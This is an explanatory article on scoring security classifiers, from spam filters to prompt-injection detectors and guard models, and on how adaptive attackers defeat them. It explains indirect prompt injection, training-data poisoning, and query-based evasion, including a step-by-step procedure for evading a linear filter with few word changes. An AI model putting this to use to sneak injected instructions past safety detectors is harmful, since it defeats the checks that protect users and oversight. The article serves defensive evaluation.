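# Adversarial robustness and ordinary accuracy in security classifiers

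## Classifiers that make security decisions and how they are normally scored

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless so that a larger system can block the harmful ones. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, antivirus vendors use them to catch malicious files, and companies that deploy language models use them to catch text that carries hostile instructions. Developers usually judge a classifier by its *ordinary accuracy*, which is its performance on a fixed test set that does not react to the classifier. The term here covers precision and recall as well as the share of correct verdicts. *Adversarial robustness* is how well the verdicts hold up when the person who writes the input wants it to pass and can rewrite it. How much a buyer can learn about robustness from ordinary accuracy depends on what the ordinary measures count.

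### From input to verdict

Most security classifiers turn an input into features, combine the features into a score and compare the score with a threshold. The surrounding system then acts on the result. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write this as g(x) = sgn(f(x)), where x is the list of features, f(x) is a real number, and its sign gives the verdict, +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Their threshold is zero. A classifier with a different threshold t flags an input when f(x) ≥ t.

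*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) closely examines SpamBayes, an email filter with public source code. During training, the filter gives every token (roughly, every word) a score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the scores of the tokens in a new message as independent evidence and combines them with a statistical procedure called Fisher's method. It then compares the combined score with two thresholds to label the message as spam, legitimate or "unsure".

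A malware detector does the same with files. According to Li and Vorobeychik, the best malware classifiers, such as those for malicious PDFs, often use yes/no features that record whether a file has a given property. The simplest detector multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. The system quarantines any file whose sum exceeds the threshold.

A prompt-injection detector scores text before it reaches a language model. An agent is a language model that calls tools (email search, calendar lookup, a web browser) to carry out a user's task. In the usual setup, described by Liu (2026) in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the detector scores every tool output before it reaches the agent. If a score exceeds the threshold, which is 0.5 by default for the detectors in Liu's comparison, the system either drops the output or stops the task and asks a human.

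### Prompt injection and guard models

An application built on a language model combines its designer's instructions with text from other sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits this combination of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party. The injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when an attacker plants it in something the application later fetches, such as a product review or a calendar event's description. A passage's position in the input does not determine whether the model treats it as data or as an instruction, so an agent that looks up the calendar event may act on the attacker's text.

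A guard model is a separate model that labels a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard helped establish this approach, according to *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026). WildGuard, a later example, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

Guard models and injection detectors overlap, but they detect different things. A request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe without being an injection. The instruction "Forward the last invoice to this address" seems harmless, but it is an injection if it appears in a web page that an agent fetched for another purpose.

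### Counting the errors

By convention, malicious inputs are the positives. A true positive is a malicious input the classifier flags, and a false negative is one it lets through. A false positive, or false alarm, is a benign input it flags, and a true negative is one it lets through.

Take 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier that flags 99% of the malicious inputs and 1% of the benign ones.

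| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 990 false positives (FP) | 98,010 true negatives (TN) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,980 | 98,020 | 100,000 |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | share of malicious inputs flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% |
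| False positive rate | share of benign inputs flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged inputs that are malicious | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 99% |
| Base rate | share of all inputs that are malicious | (TP + FN) / all inputs | 1% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 66% |

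Half of the alarms are false, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time on both malicious and benign inputs. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that passes everything gets all 99,000 benign inputs right and also scores 99%. A passed input is very probably harmless, since only 10 of the 98,020 passed inputs are malicious.

Recall means little without the false positive rate. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports both for several public models on detecting injections in retrieved documents. Prompt-Guard-86M, a small injection detector from Meta, had a recall of 90.0%, and a classifier from the company ProtectAI had 88.8%, but the Meta model flagged 69% of the benign inputs and the ProtectAI model flagged 7%. Llama Guard 3 1B, the general guard model in the comparison, caught 43.7% of the attacks and flagged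 45.9% of the benign inputs, so flagging 45% of all inputs at random would have worked about as well. The paper proposes a competing detector, which is a reason for some caution about its baselines.

Shire and Kim also found that Llama Guard 3 1B catches far fewer injections than detectors trained for the purpose. Its false positive rate was 18% on their benign test prompts, which discuss security topics without attacking anything, compared with 38% and 47% for two models they had trained on injections. The gap between 18% and 45.9% for the same guard model shows that a false positive rate depends on the benign inputs as well as the classifier.

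The false alarm rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts tool outputs or whole tasks. Liu ran a detector called PIGuard on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, and it flagged 29.5% of them at its default threshold. An agent needs several outputs to finish a task, and one false alarm is enough to stop it, so the same detector would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. When the classifier is a language model, the evaluator must also decide how to treat answers that are not verdicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from these measures, except where it explicitly counts refusals as flags.

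### How the base rate sets precision

Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class, so they do not change when the mix of malicious and benign inputs changes. Precision does. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With r = 99% and f = 1%, precision is 99% when half of the inputs are malicious, 50% when one in a hundred is, 9% when one in a thousand is, and about 1% when one in ten thousand is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example of the last case, in which a patient who tests positive on a "99% accurate" test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

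Axelsson then applied the formula to programs that watch computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate must fall to 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be genuine. Lowering recall to 70% at that false positive rate only reduces precision to 58%. With perfect recall but a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms. The traffic figures are old assumptions, but the conclusion that false alarms are the main limit depends only on attacks being rare.

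Test sets usually hide this effect because they contain about as many attacks as benign inputs. In Shire and Kim's test set, 53% of the prompts are injections, and their best detector has an F1 of 0.988. They calculated that, at the same threshold, its precision would be 89% if 10% of inputs were injections, 43% if 1% were, and 7% if one in a thousand were.

### Thresholds and calibration

Lowering the threshold makes a classifier flag more inputs, both malicious and benign, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes this measure of ranking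 from performance in deployment, where a system has to allow or block inputs at one threshold and can tolerate only so many false alarms. A classifier with a large area under the curve may still miss too many malicious inputs when the false positive rate is kept low.

When Liu raised PIGuard's threshold until its false positive rate on AgentDojo outputs fell to 1%, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected outputs. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% at the same false positive rate. Liu reports recall at a 1% false positive rate throughout, reasoning that a system that screens every tool output processes far more benign outputs than injected ones.

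The threshold must be chosen before deployment, and that choice is subject to error. *PVDetector* (2026) sets it so that at most one of 100 randomly sampled benign queries triggers an alarm. At the lowest threshold this rule allows, there is roughly a one in five chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 3%. Shire and Kim instead chose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set. They trained their best detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the selected threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

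Another way to choose the threshold is to compare the costs of the two kinds of error. If the score p is the true probability that the input is malicious, flagging is worthwhile when p exceeds C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss), where C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.05.

That rule works only if the score means what it appears to mean, and calibration is the name for this property. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value p,

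P(input is malicious | score = p) = p.

Among inputs that score about 0.9, then, about 90% should be malicious. To measure the departure from this on a test set, an evaluator can sort the N inputs into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |m_b − s_b|,

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b, m_b the share of them that are malicious, and s_b their average score. (Engineers also speak of "calibrating a threshold" when they adjust it to meet a target such as 1% false alarms. That procedure leaves the meaning of the score alone.)

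Calibration, like precision, depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.9 is correct when half of the inputs are malicious, it means the odds that an input is malicious are 9 to 1. When one input in a hundred is malicious, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Recalibration can correct the probability, but it can't make the classifier better at distinguishing the classes. Shire and Kim tried temperature scaling, which divides the raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. Calibration improved, but the false positive rate did not change because the method keeps all inputs in the same order.

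### Evasion, poisoning and the assumption behind the scores

Attackers can interfere with a classifier during training or deployment. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model, and evasion in the deployment stage, where the attacker can change only the inputs. Evasion here means changing a harmful input so that the classifier passes it.

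The spam filter SpamBayes has faced both evasion and poisoning. Spammers try to evade it by disguising telltale words or padding messages with innocent ones. Huang and colleagues poisoned it by sending emails containing a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, it treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and began to filter out legitimate mail, which might lead a user to switch it off. Poisoning can also make later attacks harder to detect. In Huang and colleagues' work on a detector of abnormal network traffic, an attacker who added 10% to the average traffic during training raised the share of later attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%. Defences against poisoning concern where training data comes from and who can alter it. The rest of the discussion is about evasion, which does not require access to the training data.

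All the measures above describe a finite test set. Using them to predict future performance requires assuming that test inputs and future inputs come from the same distribution. Li and Vorobeychik formalize this assumption for training. They treat the training inputs as draws from an unknown distribution D and describe conventional learning as picking the parameters with the smallest average loss on those draws, usually with a penalty for complexity. If the test inputs are fresh independent draws from D, and future inputs will be too, recall on the test set is an unbiased estimate of future recall, with an error that shrinks as the test set grows. A recall of 99% on 1,000 malicious test inputs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

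The assumption is that the base rate stays the same and that malicious and benign inputs continue to resemble those of the same class in the test set. Recall and the false positive rate require only the second condition. Precision and calibration require both, although an evaluator who knows the new base rate can correct for the change with the formulas above.

Assuming that the malicious class is stable means assuming something about what attackers will write. Shire and Kim make this assumption explicit in their threat model, where the attacker draws from a fixed distribution over six kinds of injection, gets no feedback from the detector and does not adapt. The recall figures in *PIDS-Bench* measure how well detectors catch that attacker's injections.

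## Why precision, recall and calibration fail when an attacker writes the input

Recall looks like a property of the classifier, but it is an average over malicious inputs, so it depends on which inputs go into the average. Harmful content can reach a classifier in many *presentations*, meaning concrete forms such as a particular wording, encoding or file layout. Number the presentations 1 to k. If a share w_i of the malicious inputs use presentation i, and the classifier flags a share r_i of those, then

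recall = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k.

Recall is the average of the detection rates r_i for each way of presenting an attack, weighted by how often each presentation occurs. Once the defender has trained the classifier and set its threshold, the r_i are fixed, but the weights can still change. In a test set, the weights reflect the mix of attacks the collectors gathered. In use, the attacker chooses them after the defender has fixed the classifier, and can put all the weight on the presentation with the lowest r_i. A classifier with a measured recall of 99% can miss one presentation every time, provided that presentation makes up no more than 1% of the test attacks. If the test set has no examples of a presentation, the test gives no information about it.

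*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes this failure as a switch of distributions. The defender tests the classifier on inputs drawn from one distribution, p_data, but the attacker supplies inputs from another, p_adv. In the paper's example, a detector of faked images is 99% accurate on a random collection of real and fake images. A propagandist with several anonymous accounts can upload one fake after another, see which ones the detector flags, and spread one that passes. Having passed the detector, that fake would be more credible than if no detector existed.

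Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured how many more spam messages a filter misses when the spammer adapts to it. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words. On 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, it missed 94 spam messages and flagged 2 legitimate ones. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter's word scores. The filter missed all 481 spam messages when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. False positives stayed at 2 in both cases.

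Adding words to the spam cut the filter's recall from 80% to zero, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 83% because most of the mail was legitimate. A real spammer would rarely know every word's score, so these figures are close to a worst case for this filter.

### Drift and adaptation

Classifiers also get worse when nobody is trying to beat them. New spam campaigns start, app developers adopt new functions, and old malware families die out. Machine-learning researchers call such changes *concept drift*, and the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. Ordinary drift would have happened whichever classifier the defender deployed, whereas an attacker's adaptation depends on the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues noted that learning methods built for drift allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

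Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a notation for the difference. Conventional learning assumes a single distribution D. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define the expected loss in use as

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ),

where z is an input with its correct label and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice, so changing the classifier changes both the verdicts and the inputs. A test set collected before deployment contains attacks that people wrote against some earlier filter, or against none, and it estimates the loss on that older distribution.

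Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever it is deployed, so their notation leaves out time. Time matters in security because attackers need it to find out what passes, and a filter may face quite different spam in its tenth week than in its first.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested their filter under something like ordinary drift, by training it on the linguistics mail and running it on a separate collection of spam, job notices and conference announcements. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection, and the complete change of source did less harm than an attacker's 20 well-chosen words.

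*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) notes that malware authors can often test a file against a current detector before releasing it, so the next batch of malware depends on that detector. Monitoring for drift may not reveal this. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), most drift detectors assume that changes are independent of the deployed classifier, which leaves the drift detectors themselves open to evasion.

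Drift and evasion can also add to each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) used Android apps from 2008 to 2020, trained seven kinds of detector on one year's apps, and tested them on later years' apps, both in their original form and with small adversarial changes to their features. Accuracy declined in both conditions as the gap between training and testing grew, and retraining on all earlier years recovered only part of the loss. The changes were computed against a simpler model and applied to lists of features, so the results do not establish that an attacker could make the same changes to a working app.

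### The baseline table after one successful bypass

In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are malicious, and the classifier flags 99% of the malicious inputs and 1% of the benign ones. Suppose attackers find one way of presenting an input that always passes, and use it for half of the malicious inputs. The classifier still flags 99% of the other 500, but its overall recall falls from 99% to 49.5%, and its precision falls from 50% to about 33%.

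| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 495 true positives | 505 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Benign | 990 false positives | 98,010 true negatives | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,485 | 98,515 | 100,000 |

The next table compares the measures before anyone adapts, after half of the malicious inputs adopt the presentation, and after all of them do.

| Measure | None adopt it | Half adopt it | All adopt it |
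|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 49.5% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 50% | 33.3% | 0% |
| F1 | 66% | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Malicious share of passed inputs | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% |

All three columns use the same classifier. When half of the malicious inputs adopt the presentation, a passed input becomes about 50 times as likely to be malicious. When all of them do, a passed input is slightly more likely to be malicious than an unscreened one (1.01% against 1%), because the classifier removes only benign inputs.

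An operator would have trouble noticing the switch, because accuracy barely moves and computing live recall requires knowing about the attacks that got through. The operator does see the number of alarms fall from 1,980 to 1,485 when half of the malicious inputs switch, but it would fall by the same amount if half of the attackers had given up.

Attackers can also raise precision and recall. Suppose that, after half have switched, they send another 9,000 crude attacks, of which the classifier flags 99%. Recall rises from 49.5% to 94% and precision from 33% to about 90%, but the number of malicious inputs that the classifier misses also rises, from 505 to 595.

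Computing a different metric from the same four counts does not help. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, and suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient where a test set contains unrealistically many attacks. This is good advice about rare events, but they are a separate problem from attackers changing their inputs. The Matthews coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, falls from 0.70 to 0.40 when half of the malicious inputs switch, but a defender who computed it on the old test set would still get 0.70.

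### Why a calibrated score stops being calibrated

A calibrated score of 0.9 means that 90% of the inputs with that score are malicious. Bayes' rule shows what this depends on. For an input with score s,

posterior odds = prior odds × p(s | malicious) / p(s | benign).

The prior odds come from the base rate, and a known change in the base rate is easy to correct for. The denominator of the likelihood ratio describes how benign inputs score, and most people who send them have no reason to think about the classifier. The numerator describes how malicious inputs score, which the attacker sets by choosing how to present those inputs.

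To continue the example, suppose 9,900 of the 99,000 benign inputs score about 0.001, and so do the 10 malicious inputs that the classifier misses. That is 10% of the benign inputs and 1% of the malicious ones. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are

(1/99) × (0.01/0.10) = 1/990,

or a probability of about 0.1%, which is what the score claims. Now let half of the malicious inputs adopt a presentation that scores 0.001. Counting the 5 that the classifier would have missed anyway, 505 of the 1,000 malicious inputs have this score, and the posterior odds become

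(1/99) × (0.505/0.10) ≈ 0.051,

or a probability of about 4.9%. The score is still 0.001, so it now understates the risk by a factor of almost 50.

High scores err in the other direction and overstate the probability that an input is malicious. If the inputs that switched were previously spread across the scores like the other malicious inputs, half of the malicious inputs at every high score disappear. At a score of 0.9, the odds that an input is malicious fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the true probability is about 82%.

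An attacker who could reproduce the whole distribution of benign scores would make the ratio equal to 1 everywhere, so the score would carry no information. Goodfellow expects fake images to approach this point in the long run. With enough computing power and data, a forger's best strategy is to match the distribution of real images, and a detector that sees only the image then does no better than chance.

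The attacker can also distort a classifier's confidence score without changing the label it assigns. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes ways to make a neural network overconfident, underconfident or as badly calibrated as possible while its predicted labels stay the same. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks could badly damage the reliability of the scores without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained to keep their accuracy under attack. This matters wherever people act on the score itself. If moderators review flagged posts in order of score, an attacker who lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.55 delays its review, even though the classifier still flags it.

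### Recalibration, thresholds and the ROC curve

In the example, a defender who recalibrated on recent attacks would learn that a score of 0.001 now means a 4.9% chance of malice. That figure holds only while attackers keep the same mix of presentations, because recalibration estimates the numerator from past attacks. Recalibration also requires labels for the malicious inputs that passed, which are the ones the defender is least likely to have found.

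Retraining the whole classifier has the same weakness. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds in which a spam filter and a spammer responded to each other. The spammer padded messages with words that the filter treated as innocent. After retraining, the filter treated those words as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and after the next retraining the filter treated them as innocent again. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

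Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change to the model has only a small effect on the inputs. It can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. The condition on the inputs is doubtful in security, because an attacker who abandons a presentation as soon as it stops passing can move all of the malicious traffic in response to a tiny change of threshold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, adds that a defender who keeps retraining is using a suboptimal model the whole time.

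Lowering the threshold to 0.001 in the example would catch all 1,000 malicious inputs, but it would also flag the 9,900 benign inputs with that score. The false positive rate would rise from 1% to 11%, and precision would fall to about 8%. The remaining 88,110 benign inputs score even lower. If attackers can present their inputs in a way that scores as low as those, the defender will have more false alarms and little improvement in detection.

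The area under the ROC curve depends on the attacker's behavior, even though it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It measures how often malicious inputs score higher than benign ones, and the attacker chooses the malicious inputs. That choice affects the true positive rate, on the curve's vertical axis, but not the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, which depends on benign traffic.

The area under the ROC curve can also stay high while the classifier fails. If flagged malicious and flagged benign inputs in the example are equally likely to outscore each other, the area is 0.994 before any malicious inputs switch and 0.967 after half of them do. If all of them switch, recall at the original threshold falls to zero, but the area is still 0.94 because a score of 0.001 is higher than the scores of 89% of benign inputs.

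### Test scores that mislead before anyone adapts

Ordinary test scores can be wrong even when no attacker responds to the classifier, and classifiers of malicious prompts provide good evidence of this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training), prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The tested classifier was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads the prompt.

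Evaluators usually pool the datasets, shuffle them and set some prompts aside for testing, so the training set contains other prompts from the same sources. Fomin instead used *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, which trains the classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 under the usual procedure and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

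Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a source-by-source comparison of accuracy, but the two figures for each source come from different samples.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy when the source is in training | Accuracy when the source is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
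| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The losses range from about 1 point to 25, and a high score under the usual procedure does not predict how large the loss will be. Detection also depends on the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used Llama-3.1-8B and none when it used the small model Qwen-3.5-2B.

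One explanation is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets. In this benchmark, six datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so knowing a prompt's source often reveals whether it is malicious. The source is also easy to recognise. A classifier that Fomin trained to do this named the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

Fomin then looked for features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a long list of more interpretable features, supplied the candidates. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i was missing, and defined its *retention* as

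r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these features dataset shortcuts. The share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

The evidence that performance dropped is stronger than the evidence that shortcuts caused the drop. Removing the shortcut features changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they explain the gap. A feature can also depend on one dataset for a legitimate reason. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts, but it also supplies almost all of the password-extraction attempts, so leaving it out removes almost all examples of that attack along with any formatting quirks. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers work on new sources. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by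 1.75 points.

Existing products did badly on indirect injections.

| Detector | Indirect injections flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta's injection detector) | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to judge each prompt | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe, default threshold, datasets left out | 66.7% | 6.8% |

These rows are not directly comparable because their false positive rates differ. When Fomin set the probe's threshold to match Llama Guard's false positive rate, the probe caught 60.4% of the indirect injections, more than twice as many as Llama Guard. At the much lower rate of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the probe caught 20.5%, fewer than Prompt Guard 2 did. The judge's figure depends on its instructions. In a separate test of four versions, detection ranged from 11% to 93%, and the version that reached 93% also flagged 18.9%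 of the benign prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and the probe is Fomin's own, but Fomin also reports the matched comparison that favours Meta's detector.

Thresholds carried over to the left-out datasets no better than accuracy did. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for some of these datasets and 0.73 for another, so no single setting suited them all. Nobody had written any of the prompts to beat Fomin's probe, so the losses come from a change of source alone. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small loss in this test may still be easy to evade on purpose.

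### What ordinary measures still measure well

An adapting attacker affects the false positive rate less than any other measure, because the rate is calculated only from benign inputs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) assumes that the attacker generates the malicious inputs, while normal use is random and determined by neither the attacker nor the defender. This assumption about normal use is reasonable for most email, files and prompts. Some legitimate senders also adapt, such as a company that rewords its newsletter to keep it out of spam folders, but they are usually trying to avoid false alarms.

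Benign traffic still varies between places and over time. Enron, a collection of business emails in Fomin's comparison, contains nothing malicious, so every error on it is a false positive. Its accuracy figures imply a false positive rate of 0.8% when Enron was in the training data and 17.4% when it was left out. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, attributes drift to changes in both benign and malicious software. A defender can account for this variation by measuring false positives on a recent sample of the traffic the classifier will screen. The sample stays informative after deployment because the people behind benign traffic mostly don't react to the classifier.

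Ordinary recall, measured on a recent and representative sample of attacks, is also a fair estimate of the share of attacks the classifier will stop when attackers do not adapt. There are many such attackers. Some reuse old malware or paste in jailbreaks they found online, and others would lose more by rewriting an attack than they would gain from getting it through.

Recall on a fixed test set is an upper limit on recall against a capable attacker who adapts the same malicious inputs. The attacker can also leave an input unchanged, so at least as many will get through. Low recall on the fixed set is therefore enough to reject a classifier. Fomin's probe flagged 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training, and an attacker who reworded the requests well could only reduce that share.

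## What the attacker knows, pays and can repeat

Rewording a harmful request takes effort and may spoil it, so many attackers lower the classifier's recall much less than they could. How far they go depends on what they know about the classifier, how much effort each change takes, how much it weakens the request, and how many attempts they get. A *threat model* is a statement of these conditions and of what the attacker wants and can change. An *attack budget* is the limit a tester places on an attacker, such as a number of queries or edited words.

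### The cheapest edit that passes

Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a filter's owner and a spammer, and give each a payoff for every outcome. Their experiments used these values.

| Outcome | Owner's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks spam | 1 | 0 |
| Filter delivers spam | −1 | 20 |
| Filter delivers legitimate mail | 1 | 0 |
| Filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

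The owner may also have to pay to measure a feature. That cost is negligible for email, but it can be large in counter-terrorism, where checks take staff and equipment. The spammer's cost of editing a message is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know all these values and that the spammer knows the filter's word scores.

Their naive Bayes filter adds up the word scores to get the log odds that a message is spam, and its threshold weighs the costs of the two kinds of error. With a penalty of 10, blocking a legitimate message leaves the owner 11 worse off than delivering it, and delivering spam leaves the owner 2 worse off than blocking it. The filter therefore flags a message when the odds of spam exceed a threshold of 11/2 = 5.5. The *gap* is the amount by which a message's log odds exceed the logarithm of the threshold. To get the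 message through, the spammer needs a set of edits whose gains (reductions in the log odds) add up to at least the gap, and wants the cheapest such set:

minimise Σ cost_j subject to Σ gain_j ≥ gap.

Suppose the gap is 3 and the attacker can choose from three edits. Edit A gains 2 and costs 1, edit B gains 1.5 and costs 1, and edit C gains 3 and costs 3.

| Edits | Total gain | Total cost | Does the message pass? |
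|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | No |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| C | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| A and B | 3.5 | 2 | Yes |
| A and C | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 6.5 | 5 | Yes |

The lowest-cost evasion combines edits A and B, for a total cost of 2. The spammer makes them only if getting the message through is worth more than 2, and otherwise sends it unchanged.

Picking the edits with the most gain per unit of cost works here but can fail. Without B, that rule would pick A and then also need C, for a total cost of 4, although C alone would be enough at a cost of 3. The general task is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution, but Dalvi and colleagues approximated the solution to any desired precision by rounding the gains. Planning the edits took less than 5 milliseconds per email when each added or replaced word cost the same, and about half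 a second when the cost depended on a word's length.

The owner can influence this calculation without changing the filter's accuracy on a fixed test set. If edit B cost 2.5 instead of 1, the cheapest evasion would be C, at 3, and a spammer who values success at 2.5 would give up.

A higher penalty for false alarms also makes evasion easier. Increasing the penalty for blocking legitimate mail from 10 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 5.5 to 500.5, which shrinks every gap by about 4.5. The message in the example would then pass without any edits.

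Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the spammer's edits. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have edited into that one, and adds their probabilities to the probability of the message occurring as spam. It missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, compared with 481 for the ordinary filter, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, compared with 408. These gains depend on the filter's owner knowing the spammer's costs and on the spammer planning against the ordinary filter.

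### Learning the filter from its verdicts

A real spammer can't usually read the word scores. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead assumes that the attacker can query the filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see whether it passes. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and a cost function that scores departures from it. The attacker must find a passing message whose score is close to the lowest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

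Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always evade a linear filter with yes/no features by changing at most twice the minimum number of words.

1. Start from the message that passes, and list every word in which it differs from the ideal message.
2. Undo the differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes.
3. Try to replace any two remaining differences with a single new one.
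4. Repeat until neither kind of step works.

When the method stops, no passing message has fewer than half as many changes as the one it found. If such a message existed, at least one of its changes would have more effect than two of the current changes combined, so step 3 would have found a swap. The attacker never has to learn the whole filter. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for it.

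Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of the method on two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They imagined a spammer who could send messages to a test account, see which ones arrived, and change only words from a fixed list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
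| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

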